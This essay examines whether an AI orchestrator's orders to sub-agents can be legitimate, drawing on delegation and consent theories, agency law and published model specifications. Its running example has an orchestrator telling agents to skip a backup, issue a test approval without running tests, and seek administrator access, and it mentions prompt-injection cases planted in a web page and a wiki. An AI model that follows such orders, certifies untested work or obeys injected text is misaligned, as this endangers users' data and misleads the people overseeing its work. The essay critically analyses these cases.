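# What Would Make an AI Agent's Authority over Other Agents Legitimate

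## What authority is, and how AI agents come to direct one another

In moral and political philosophy, authority is a right or power to direct what others do. Most of the literature concerns states and their citizens, though employers, officers and parents also claim authority. Questions about authority now arise in software too, because developers have begun to run AI agents in groups. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by editing files, running code, buying services or sending messages. In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, called its sub-agents, and directs their work. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

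Developers train language models to follow instructions, so sub-agents often follow an orchestrator's orders. Whether they should is a separate question, because an orchestrator can misread its principal, go beyond what the principal wanted, or order something that harms people outside the arrangement. Philosophers distinguish orders that people merely obey from orders they have a duty to obey.

### What "authority" means

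The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) distinguishes theoretical authority, or expertise, from practical authority, which is the power to give someone a reason to act by telling them to. A doctor who reads a scan and says that a bone is broken has theoretical authority and gives the patient a reason to believe it, while an officer who tells a driver to pull over has practical authority. An expert may have no practical authority. The doctor can be right about the bone and still have no power to require the patient to have surgery.

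A government has de facto practical authority when people generally obey it and many of them believe it has the right to give orders, whether or not it does. Its authority is legitimate when it is morally justified, so that its orders do give people the reasons it claims they give. Sociologists in the tradition of Max Weber often call an authority legitimate when its subjects accept it as such, but most political philosophers would call that de facto authority. Similarly, an engineer who reports that a group of agents "recognises" its orchestrator is describing the agents' behaviour, which does not settle whether the orchestrator's authority is morally justified.

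Even in the moral sense, "authority" may mean any of three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates:

- A liberty to issue and enforce orders. Whoever has it does no wrong by commanding and coercing, but nobody need have a duty to comply.
- A power to impose duties. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour changes what drivers are obliged to do, much as a person who makes a promise changes their own obligations.
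- A claim-right to rule. The authority has both the liberty and the power, and its subjects' duties correspond to a right that it holds against them.

Some philosophers also defend a position between the liberty and the full power. They hold that people must not interfere with an authority's enforcement but have no duty to obey the authority.

The liberty is the easiest of these to confuse with the rest. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) repeats the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who knocks out and locks up carriers of a dangerous disease. That person may be justified, yet exercises no authority over the carriers. Similarly, an orchestrator may be right to shut down a malfunctioning sub-agent, but this doesn't show whether the sub-agent had any reason to follow its earlier instructions. For orders between agents, the power to impose duties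 matters most. Readers who doubt that a program can have duties can treat this as a question about design, and ask which orders a well-built agent should act on and for what reasons.

### What an order changes

Suppose a warehouse manager tells an employee to stack a delivery against the north wall, but the employee thinks the south wall would be quicker. If the manager has authority over where things go, the employee now has a reason to use the north wall because the manager said so. If the manager had said "south", the employee would have had the same sort of reason to use the south wall. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason because, within limits, it comes from who gave the order, whatever the order was.

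Most theorists agree that legitimate orders give reasons of this kind, but they disagree about how such reasons interact with opposing ones. On one view, an order is a very weighty reason. The employee weighs it against other reasons, such as the time lost by using the north wall, and it normally outweighs them. Raz holds that an order gives a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of the employee's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. He analyses it as a content-independent reason to do the act, combined with a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons for or against it. The employee may still believe that the south wall is better, and may say so, but may not act on that belief.

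Star and Delmas use the speed limit to show why anyone would accept such a restriction. A driver who works out the fastest safe speed for every stretch of road will make mistakes. If treating the posted limit as settled brings her closer, over time, to what she already had reason to do, then on Raz's account the limit replaces her own calculation.

An order pre-empts only some of the reasons against following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager with authority over employees' duties in the workplace. The manager's order can displace the objection that another way of working would be more efficient, but it may not displace the objection that the work is dangerous or immoral. If the stack the manager ordered against the north wall would block a fire exit, the order does not weaken the employee's reason not to build it.

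Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, compares the business that deploys Claude to a relatively trusted manager, whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without being given reasons. Its example is an airline that tells a customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to predict delays, and would comply. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it gets. Part of this is theoretical authority, since the employee infers from the instruction that there is probably a good reason for it. A strictly content-independent reason to comply would still hold if the employee learned that the manager had chosen between two acceptable options by tossing a coin.

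### How an orchestrator directs other agents

In the system that OpenAI documents for GPT-6.2 and other recent models, a user's request goes to a root agent, which judges whether the task divides into independent parts. If it does, the root agent starts sub-agents and writes each one's first assignment. It can then send a sub-agent more information, give it further work, interrupt it in the middle of a turn, or wait to hear from it. It can also list all the agents with their status and the last task each one received. Sub-agents can start other sub-agents. By default, no more than three sub-agents work at a time, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many levels of sub-agents there can be. When a sub-agent finishes, its answer goes to the agent above it, and the root agent combines the results into the reply that the user reads.

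The agent that hands out the work also chooses how much of the earlier conversation to pass on. A sub-agent may therefore see an order without seeing the request that is supposed to justify it.

Delegation in the full sense requires more than splitting up work in this way. To delegate is to give another agent power to act, or to give orders, on one's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as sub-tasks, and that current systems mostly rely on rules of thumb that leave this out. Every delegation has a scope: the acts, resources, costs and times it covers. Engineers can enforce parts of a scope with permissions and credentials, but what an agent can do may still differ from what its principal meant it to do.

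How an orchestrator stands to the agents it directs depends a good deal on what those agents are.

In OpenAI's system, sub-agents use the same model and tools as the root agent. Built-in instructions, which developers cannot remove, state that all the agents are "equally intelligent and capable". The root agent may know more about what the user wants because it received the request directly. But it has no general advantage in judgement, so its position at the top of the tree comes from how the system assigns roles.

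**Sub-agents on another model.** Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an "engineering lead" that runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and hands work to a code reviewer and a test writer, both on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The developer defines each specialist's model and standing instructions beforehand. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent guide for the coding tool Codex, includes a reviewer whose standing instructions are to put correctness, security and missing tests first. Such a sub-agent takes direction from both the developer who configured it and the orchestrator that assigns its work, and the two can conflict. In an interactive Codex session, when a sub-agent needs approval for an action, the request goes to the human user rather than the orchestrator.

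Anthropic's guide describes the opposite arrangement, in which an agent can consult an "advisor", a model at least as capable as its own, when it is planning, stuck or about to finish. The advisor offers guidance and the agent keeps doing the work, so the advisor has expertise without practical authority. The engineering lead, by contrast, has at least the position of someone who gives orders. A system can therefore have either expertise or practical authority without the other.

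**Agents that belong to another firm** usually receive tasks through a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page presents it as a common way for agents from different organisations to delegate tasks without revealing how they work inside. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the calling agent gets a public card listing the other agent's skills and how to reach it, an identifier for the task, and reports of the task's state. It cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Under the protocol, the other agent can reject the task or stop to ask for more information or authorisation, as well as complete the task or fail at it.

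Anthropic distinguishes these relationships by role. An orchestrator that runs on Claude counts as the operator or user for its own sub-agents, so they should treat its messages roughly as they would those from a business or person using Claude. The orchestrator should treat whatever the sub-agents send back as information, including any instructions it contains. Claude has no obligation to follow instructions from an agent that acts for someone else.

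Giving an agent a title may achieve little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt named an agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, another prescribed types of team, and a third left the agents to organise themselves. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases. The researchers measured how well the agents coordinated, so the result does not show whether agents ignored the CEO or followed it to no effect. The paper also reports that agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result, and stumble when they deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

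### Three orders in a database migration

A manager at a small company asks an orchestrator to move the company's customer records to a new database by midnight, for at most $200. The manager says nothing about backups or tests. By 10 p.m. the work is behind schedule, and the orchestrator sends three messages. It tells a coding agent, which runs on the same model, to skip the backup. It tells a testing agent, which runs on a smaller model and has standing instructions from the company's developers, to approve the work without running the last tests. It also asks an agent belonging to the new database's vendor for administrator access.

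An agent may act on all three messages. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They observe that current models comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety filter or conflict with a system instruction. The agents in a session of Anthropic's system also share files and stored credentials, so a coding agent might well be able to start the migration no matter who told it to.

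An agent can also have authority without the access it needs to use it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical police agent that has the authority to make an arrest but cannot reach the databases and channels it would need to do so. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) presents a formal model in which institutional power is a separate category, and recommends that system designers check whether an agent's powers match its abilities. The orchestrator in the migration has plenty of ability, but its institutional powers are in doubt.

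The order *Skip the backup* is effective if the coding agent starts copying records without saving them first. It is binding only if something gives the orchestrator the power to decide this for the coding agent. The manager's deadline and budget are relevant, because a backup takes time and storage, but neither determines who may decide to put the records at risk. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, for which they want stricter safeguards than for drafting an email. A migration that fails halfway without a backup could also cause irreversible loss. As with the fire exit, the order's scope therefore matters. The order might displace the coding agent's view that a backup is worth twenty minutes and still leave in force the reason that customers could lose their data. If the orchestrator had instead written that a complete copy from that afternoon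 already existed, it would have given the coding agent a reason to believe that the backup was unnecessary, and the coding agent could have checked that the copy existed.

An orchestrator that tells a testing agent to "approve without the last tests" is giving it two instructions. The first is to stop testing, which an orchestrator short of time might have the power to order. The second is to give an approval. Anyone who reads the approval, including the manager, will take it to mean that the work has passed, and an order cannot make that true. For the message to be binding, the orchestrator would need authority over what the agent certifies as well as how it spends its time, and the developers who gave the agent its standing instructions may have meant to withhold authority over certification. The agent could meet the deadline without misleading anyone by writing "approved, last tests not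 run", though that is not what the orchestrator asked for.

When the orchestrator tells the vendor's agent to *grant administrator access*, it is making a request, and the recipient of a request ordinarily decides whether to agree. The vendor's agent works for the vendor. It may grant access because the message looks official, but the orchestrator would then get what it wanted without having had any right to it. The message would bind the vendor's agent only if something linked the two firms, such as a contract that entitles the customer to this level of access and allows an agent to claim it on the customer's behalf. The vendor's agent would also need some way to tell that the orchestrator speaks for the customer. Administrator access may extend beyond that customer's records, in which case the vendor's other customers also have a stake in the decision.

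Four accounts of legitimate authority differ on what could make such orders binding. On the delegation account, the orchestrator's orders bind only as far as its principal has given it the power to issue them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly describes a user who delegates to an agent as "transferring her authority". On the consent account, orders bind only agents that have agreed to take the orchestrator's direction, or whose owners have agreed for them. On Raz's service account, they bind when the directed agent would do better at what it already has reason to do by following them than by relying on its own judgement. On the procedural account, they bind when they come from a decision-making process that is fair and open to the parties concerned.

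## The delegation view: an agent's authority comes only from the people it acts for

On the delegation view, an orchestrator has only the authority that a human principal, or an organisation run by humans, has given it. Whether an order is legitimate therefore depends on who gave the orchestrator its authority and whether that authority covers the order.

Voting by proxy works the same way. Kleinberger (2011), in a law textbook, gives the example of a shareholder who cannot attend a company's annual meeting and signs a form that lets someone else cast the votes. The proxy holder may own no shares, yet the votes count in full because they are the shareholder's. If the shareholder has 100 votes, the proxy holder can cast only those 100, no matter how well informed the proxy holder is.

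The view has a good deal in its favour when the agents are AI systems. It explains how an orchestrator can be in charge of equally capable sub-agents, which is because a person gave it the job. It also explains why a sub-agent should sometimes carry out an order it thinks is mistaken. A company is entitled to choose the slower of two databases for its own records, and an orchestrator that passes on this choice does not have to persuade the coding agent that it is the better one.

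Tracing also keeps a person answerable for every order. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that agency law lets people act through others but keeps them liable for their choices. If an orchestrator could create its own authority, sub-agents would have a duty to follow some orders for which no person had accepted responsibility. Tracing would also make a sub-agent harder to hijack, because an official-sounding or well-argued message doesn't show that a principal gave the sender any authority.

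### Agency law on sub-agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US legal rules for people who act for others and for the helpers those people appoint. It defines agency as a relationship of trust in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

Because an AI model is not a legal person, the rules apply directly to the people and firms that use AI agents, and only by analogy to the agents themselves. "Authority" also has a narrower meaning here than in philosophy, mainly the power to change the principal's legal position. In another of Kleinberger's examples, the manager of an apartment building commits the owner by accepting a student as a tenant. But the American Law Institute also gives agents a duty to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated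 by the principal". An orchestrator's claim to direct other agents would have to rest on something like that designation.

Suppose the apartment manager hires a clerk to check applications. The clerk is a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The clerk is an agent of both the manager and the owner, and works under the control of both. If the owner tells the clerk to accept students and the manager says to reject them, the owner's instruction takes priority under the delegation view, because the manager's power over the clerk came from the owner.

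An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, which normally means the principal has agreed. The agreement can be implicit. An owner who hires one person to run 400 apartments presumably expects that person to take on staff, but someone who picks a particular lawyer for a delicate negotiation may expect that lawyer to attend in person.

Common-law courts have traditionally made an exception for emergencies. An agent may appoint a substitute without permission when something unforeseen threatens the principal's interests and the agent cannot reach the principal in time. If a pipe bursts while the manager is in hospital and the owner is on a long flight, the manager may send someone else. This fits the delegation view well enough, since almost any owner would want the manager to do so. The exception would not cover an agent that is running late on a deadline it has known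 about from the start.

The analogy between human and AI agents is weakest on responsibility. A human agent answers to the principal for what a subagent does, and the principal can dismiss the agent or sue for the loss. Nobody can recover money from an orchestrator, so the loss falls on the firm that deployed it or on whoever that firm can hold liable. A principal therefore has more reason to control an orchestrator's choice of subagents than a building owner has to control a manager's.

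### Claims of authority and relayed approvals

Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that action. The principal does not have to spell out every step. For example, a manager who asks an agent to have customer records in a new database by midnight has authorised it to copy the files, even without mentioning copying.

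An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal communicated. Suppose a company lists its orchestrator as its technical contact on a vendor's website but privately tells it to buy nothing. If the orchestrator orders extra storage, the vendor may be able to hold the company to the purchase. The orchestrator has still broken its duty to the company, because an agent must stay within its actual authority. Apparent authority protects outsiders who rely on appearances, but it does not show that the agent had any right to act as it did.

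Both kinds of authority begin with something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot enlarge its authority by claiming more. If the orchestrator writes "I have full authority over this migration" and the company has done nothing to support that claim, the coding agent has learned only that the orchestrator makes it. If claiming authority were enough to have it, any agent could give itself unlimited authority, and a principal could never limit a delegation.

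A relayed approval is harder to assess, because it may well be true. Suppose the orchestrator tells the coding agent that the manager has agreed to skip the backup. Only the manager's agreement can authorise this, so if the manager did not agree, the step is unauthorised even if the orchestrator's report is honest and confident. The report is evidence that the manager agreed, and its strength depends on how reliable the orchestrator is and whether the manager left any record. It also matters that the orchestrator is behind schedule and would find the approval convenient.

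This evidence weakens as it passes from agent to agent. If each of four agents relays an approval correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the last recipient gets a correct report only about 81 per cent of the time. That may be reliable enough for naming a file, but before deleting one, it makes sense to check with the person who reportedly approved it.

Even a real approval may not cover the act in question. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that a principal's consent to an agent's conduct is effective only if it covers a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction, and the agent discloses the material facts the principal does not already know. The rule concerns conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties to the principal, such as using the principal's property for the agent's own purposes, but the same reasoning applies to approvals given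 to AI agents. A manager who answers "fine" when the orchestrator proposes to "save time on storage" has not knowingly agreed to go without a backup.

### The Model Spec's levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, applies much the same view to software. OpenAI assigns every instruction a level of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one. The October 2025 version ranks the levels as follows.

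| Level | Where the instructions come from | Their force |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Nobody can override them |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's own system messages | Only root instructions override them |
| Developer | The developer of the application, and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions override them |
| User | The person using the application, and some defaults in the Spec | Developer instructions and everything above override them |
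| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Developers and users can override them, even by implication |
| No authority | Messages from the assistant (the model itself) and from tools, quoted text, files and images | The model treats them as information |

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web browser. If the model opens a web page containing an instruction for all language models to add a certain link to their answers, that instruction reaches the model as a tool message, and the model should not act on it.

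An instruction from higher up can give authority to text that would otherwise have none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a customer-service assistant for a shop, Acme, and forbids it to offer free shipping. The developer also pastes in a customer's preferences and tells the model to follow them only on style. In those preferences, the customer asks the model to thank them for shopping at Acme and to grant any shipping discount they request. When the customer asks for free shipping, the model should refuse and thank them for shopping at Acme. OpenAI also counts leaving out the thanks as an error, because the developer gave the preferences authority over style.

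People also delegate without saying so. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, so the assistant may treat the file as having some of the user's authority. It should still check the file's contents. OpenAI describes a user who tells the model to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The user delegated authority to the page, but almost certainly not for that change, so the model should ask before going further.

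Orchestrators have no authority level of their own in this scheme, so the authority of their orders depends on how those orders reach a sub-agent. The application labels each message as coming from a developer, a user, the assistant or a tool, and the model cannot change that label. An orchestrator therefore gains no authority by claiming to speak for the developer. But a developer could delegate user-level authority to an orchestrator by building an application that delivers its messages as user messages. Anthropic's rule that sub-agents treat a Claude orchestrator as their operator or user has a similar effect.

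OpenAI is stricter than agency law about who may appoint sub-agents. Its 2025 Spec lists starting sub-agents as a high-risk activity that needs explicit authorisation, and any sub-agents must keep to the scope of the original task.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, including an August revision that mostly concerned other matters, such as how models should relate to teenagers (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A larger revision on 29 October 2026 arranged the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),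 OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

Some of the new guidance applies directly to orders between agents. Mowshowitz points to a note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. In one of the new examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when a supplier's bank details have changed. The user has authorised it to pay the supplier, but the new details are only evidence of where the supplier wants the money sent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

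### Who authorised the person at the top?

Every chain of delegation starts with someone whose power did not come from anyone else in the chain. The orchestrator in the database migration gets its power from the manager, who gets it from the company. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI sets the root rules and then "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to system messages, developers and users. Delegation does not explain what gives the company, or OpenAI, the right to direct anyone. Similarly, a set of title deeds may show an unbroken series of sales without showing that the first seller had any right to the land.

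OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for having a chain of command. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. It prefers to leave most decisions to developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. This is a fair argument for giving users a good deal of power, but it does not explain why OpenAI should set the outer limits. Anyone at the company may propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve them after considering public feedback. Whether public participation could give an AI developer authority is a question for the procedural account.

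Defenders of the delegation view can answer that the chain starts with ownership. A company may use software on its own servers as it likes, so if AI agents are simply tools, like spreadsheets, it needs no further right to direct them. This works when a company reorganises its own files, but it does not extend to what other people own or to their interests in what the company holds, such as its customers' privacy. The company also does not usually own the model. It pays a developer for access, so its right to direct the model depends on their agreement.

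*Contract* fills some of that gap. A developer accepts OpenAI's terms to use its models, then sets terms for its own users. These agreements explain why a developer's instructions can outrank a user's, and why both must stay within OpenAI's limits. But a contract binds only the people who make it. The customers whose records the company stores may have agreed to its privacy policy, yet they made no agreement with OpenAI and had no part in appointing the orchestrator.

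Public law can apply to people who have not agreed to anything. Legislatures and courts decide which organisations may act as principals and which instructions are lawful, and they can forbid an act that both parties to a contract want. An agent has no authority to give an unlawful order, because its principal had no power to grant that authority. This reply goes further than the other two, but it relies on the authority of the state, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

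Adamo (2023), in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans*, also uses delegation to justify the state's authority. A political authority is legitimate when it makes adequate plans for society and gives the public a basic justification for them. Its subjects then have a duty to delegate their planning powers to it, whether or not they have chosen to. In this account, the people who receive orders delegate to the authority that issues them, whereas an orchestrator receives its power from a principal above it. Adamo also warns that a state is not legitimate merely because society needs coordination and the state can provide it. Likewise, being good at coordinating other agents does not by itself make an orchestrator legitimate.

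The delegation view therefore explains how authority passes down a chain, but depends on some other account to justify the authority at the top. This is a minor problem in much office work, because nobody disputes that a company may move its own database. It is more serious when the authority at the top is disputed, as with root rules that apply to every user of a model whether or not those users had any say in them.

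### Agents with different principals

Suppose ten haulage firms each send an AI agent to book the same loading bay for 8 a.m. Each agent acts on its own firm's instructions, but none of the firms has authority over the others, so on the delegation view no agent has the authority to order another to wait. That seems correct, since an agent should not gain authority over a rival's agent just by claiming it. But the firms' separate instructions don't determine which agent goes first.

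The firms could agree by contract to let one agent assign the slots. Agency law allows several people, called coprincipals, to appoint the same agent. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent that acts for several principals in a transaction among them must act in good faith towards each, tell each about the others, disclose whatever would reasonably affect their judgement, and deal fairly with them all. These rules would forbid the scheduling agent from quietly favouring the firm that built it. An eleventh firm that had not signed the agreement would owe nothing to the scheduling agent.

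The owner of the bay could deal with the eleventh firm by refusing entry to anyone who ignores the schedule. That gives the owner's agent control of the bay, but not of what the lorries do after they leave it. A port authority could order all eleven firms to wait, whatever they had agreed, but only if a legislature had given it that power. There may be no such rule for agents that meet in a new online market or across a border.

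### The three orders traced to their sources

On the delegation view, the orchestrator has the authority to tell the coding agent to skip the backup only if there is some sign that the manager wanted this. The manager never mentioned backups, so the orchestrator has to judge what the manager would want, and few managers would risk losing every customer record to save twenty minutes. OpenAI similarly tells models to minimise irreversible costs in unclear cases, and lists a backup among the precautions to take before an irreversible step. Without further word from the manager, the order is probably outside the orchestrator's authority and does not bind the coding agent.

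The emergency exception would not justify skipping the backup even if the manager were asleep. It lets an agent act without permission to protect the principal's interests, and skipping the backup would endanger those interests. Waiting until morning would miss the deadline but keep the records safe.

If the orchestrator reports that the manager has approved, the coding agent should check, because the loss could be permanent and the orchestrator is in a hurry. An informed approval would make the order binding with respect to the company's own interests, but the manager cannot waive protections that the law or a contract gives customers. The company would also find it hard to plead ignorance if the records were lost. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows that is relevant to the agent's duties. If courts applied that rule to software,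 the orchestrator's knowledge that no backup existed would count as the company's.

The testing agent has orders from both the company's developers and an orchestrator acting for the manager. In the Spec, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, so a testing agent built on that model should keep testing unless the developers left the manager some discretion. But the company may have allowed managers to cut tests when time is short, in which case the orchestrator would have the authority to tell the testing agent to stop. It still would not have the authority to order the false approval, because the company set up the testing agent as a check on work that the orchestrator directs, and being given that work does not give the orchestrator the power to switch off the check. A manager with the right powers could decide to launch the database without the last tests and take responsibility for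 the risk.

The orchestrator's request for administrator access involves two principals, the customer company and the vendor, and the vendor's agent has to check what each has authorised. It needs to know whether the company asked for the access or only the orchestrator did. If the company had named the orchestrator as its technical contact, the vendor could reasonably treat the request as the company's own. The vendor's agent would still need the vendor's permission to grant it. The vendor may have given that permission in advance, for example by promising each customer full control of its own database and telling its agent to honour requests from verified contacts. The agent would then owe the vendor a duty to grant the access. If administrator access also opened other customers' records, the promise would not cover it, and the agent should refuse or offer access only to the company's own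 database.

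## The consent view: an agent is bound only by what it has accepted

On the consent view, nobody has a duty to obey another unless they have agreed to. An orchestrator's authority over an agent therefore depends on whether that agent, or someone entitled to answer for it, agreed to take the orchestrator's direction, rather than on who gave the orchestrator its power, as delegation theorists hold. This explains why the eleventh haulage firm, which had not agreed, owed nothing to the scheduling agent that the other ten had appointed. Consent could also fill the gap at the top of a chain of delegation, since the authority behind the orders would come from those who receive them.

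### Why obedience would need consent

Locke, in *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690), starts from people living without government. None of them has a right to command the others, because they all belong to the same species and have the same faculties, and no one is marked out as a ruler. Locke concludes that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. The philosophers A. John Simmons and Leslie Green defend a modern version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that every person has a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that only that person's consent can waive it.

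Consent to authority resembles a promise but goes further. Someone who promises to move a piano takes on one duty, while someone who agrees to take a foreman's orders all day lets the foreman create new duties, within limits. A coding agent that replies "I'll move the records" to an orchestrator has at most promised to do that task, and hasn't agreed to do whatever the orchestrator asks next.

Even explicit consent has limits. Locke argues that people cannot make themselves slaves, because they have no right to destroy themselves and "No body can give more power than he has himself." In *Forms and conditions*, an encyclopedia entry on consent, Simmons (1998) adds that consent binds only if its content is acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime. So even if the testing agent in the database migration had agreed to follow every instruction,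 it would have no duty to certify tests it never ran.

Locke allows one exception to natural equality. God could set one person above another by a clear sign, because people are their maker's property. Locke reserves this right for an all-powerful creator, so it would not extend to an AI developer, even though a developer also makes its models and publishes a ranking of who may instruct them. Simmons and Green do not rely on this exception. Parents also make their children, but few people think this gives them authority over an adult son or daughter.

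The argument is about persons, which AI agents may not be. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency and autonomy. An agent without moral status would have no natural right to waive. Its acceptance might still seem to show that it is bound, so it helps to know what acceptance requires of humans.

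### Tacit consent and Hume's ship

Few citizens have expressly agreed to obey their government, and Simmons concludes that few if any states are legitimate. Locke avoids this conclusion by appealing to tacit consent, which people give without stating it. In Simmons's example, a chairman proposes a meeting time and asks for objections, and the board members' silence counts as agreement.

Silence doesn't always count as consent. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, people must know that the situation calls for their consent, how to object, and when the period for objecting ends. That period must be definite and reasonable. Edward includes Simmons's condition that objecting must be reasonably easy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it must not have prohibitive consequences.

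In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume denies that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next has no real choice about leaving. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. The man's staying does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume also argues that even people who could easily leave consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people believe that they have owed allegiance since birth.

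The philosopher Harry Beran replies that people can bind themselves even when the alternative is terrible. People who buy health insurance because they fear the cost of illness still owe the premiums. Hume's case is different, because the man on the ship is in danger as a result of being carried aboard, whereas the insurer did not make anyone ill. But Beran's argument also covers soldiers who promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. This example is harder to dismiss, because the promise seems to bind even though the enemy is the source of the danger. Serious consequences for refusing are therefore strong evidence against consent, but they don't always rule it out.

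Who makes the proposal also matters. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, imagines that a window washer, rather than the chairman, enters the boardroom and proposes the meeting. The board's silence would not be consent, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that where nobody yet has authority, anyone may make a proposal. One of the eleven haulage agents could therefore write to the others, "I'll assign the slots unless someone objects by 7 a.m." Silence might count as consent from an agent that had power to commit its firm and could easily have objected, but it would not count from one that had not read the message.

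### What a sub-agent's acceptance amounts to

Suppose the orchestrator assigns the coding agent its part of the migration, and the coding agent replies, "Understood. I'll follow your instructions."

An agent consents only if it understands what it is doing. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must know that they are giving consent, how to refuse, and what they are being asked to agree to. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz goes further and holds that people consent only if they act in the belief that this will change someone else's rights or duties, and that observers will understand it that way. A visitor who walks past a notice of park rules may simply want to enjoy the park, and the coding agent's "Understood" may likewise be only the usual reply to an assignment. The evidence of consent would be stronger if the agent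 distinguished between receiving an instruction, promising to attempt a task and agreeing to take orders, and later behaved accordingly.

The agent must also know what it is agreeing to. If it has seen its assignment but not the manager's original request, it may not know how much the records matter or how the orchestrator came to be in charge. When it replied, nobody had mentioned dropping the backup. Its general agreement to follow instructions might cover the order in which it copies files, but it's hard to argue that it covers a decision that could destroy them.

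Whether an agent can decline depends partly on the system. An agent that receives a task through A2A can reject it, but a sub-agent in OpenAI's system has no chance to consider the job before its first assignment arrives. The sub-agent is rather like Hume's passenger, who wakes when the ship is already at sea. It may still refuse in its reply, but Simmons requires a recognised opportunity to object, not just the ability. A developer could provide that opportunity by letting each sub-agent answer yes or no before work begins.

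Asking an agent to accept its role would achieve little if the orchestrator kept starting new copies until one agreed. If each copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of accepting, at least one of ten will accept about 89 per cent of the time. An employer who interviews ten people may find one who wants the job because applicants have different lives and preferences. Ten copies of a model with the same instructions may differ only because of randomness in text generation, so one acceptance is weak evidence that the model is willing.

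An employee who refuses work may lose wages. A sub-agent earns none, and if it has no interests, it loses nothing when the orchestrator replaces it for refusing, but only because nothing can harm it. If being shut down or retrained does harm the agent, refusing could harm it far more than losing a job harms an employee.

Some of the pressure may also come before the agent receives any order. Suppose a developer rewards a model during training for accepting assignments and penalises it for refusing. By the time the model works as a sub-agent, it is already disposed to agree, so nobody needs to threaten it. Simmons's entry on consent rules out agreements obtained through undue influence or exploitation. A developer that sells multi-agent systems has both shaped its sub-agents' readiness to accept and benefits from it. A human employer who could rewrite applicants' preferences before offering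 them a contract would struggle to show that they had agreed freely.

### The firm behind the vendor's agent

The vendor's agent is an easier case, because a firm can give the consent. The vendor can read a contract, take legal advice, ask for better terms or turn the customer away. The agent's own preferences don't matter, because it only carries out what the vendor has agreed to. The consent view therefore relies on delegation here.

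Agreeing to provide a service is also different from agreeing to take orders. A vendor that promises customers access to their own records has not given the orchestrator general authority over its agent. Nor can the vendor and the customer company consent on behalf of the vendor's other customers.

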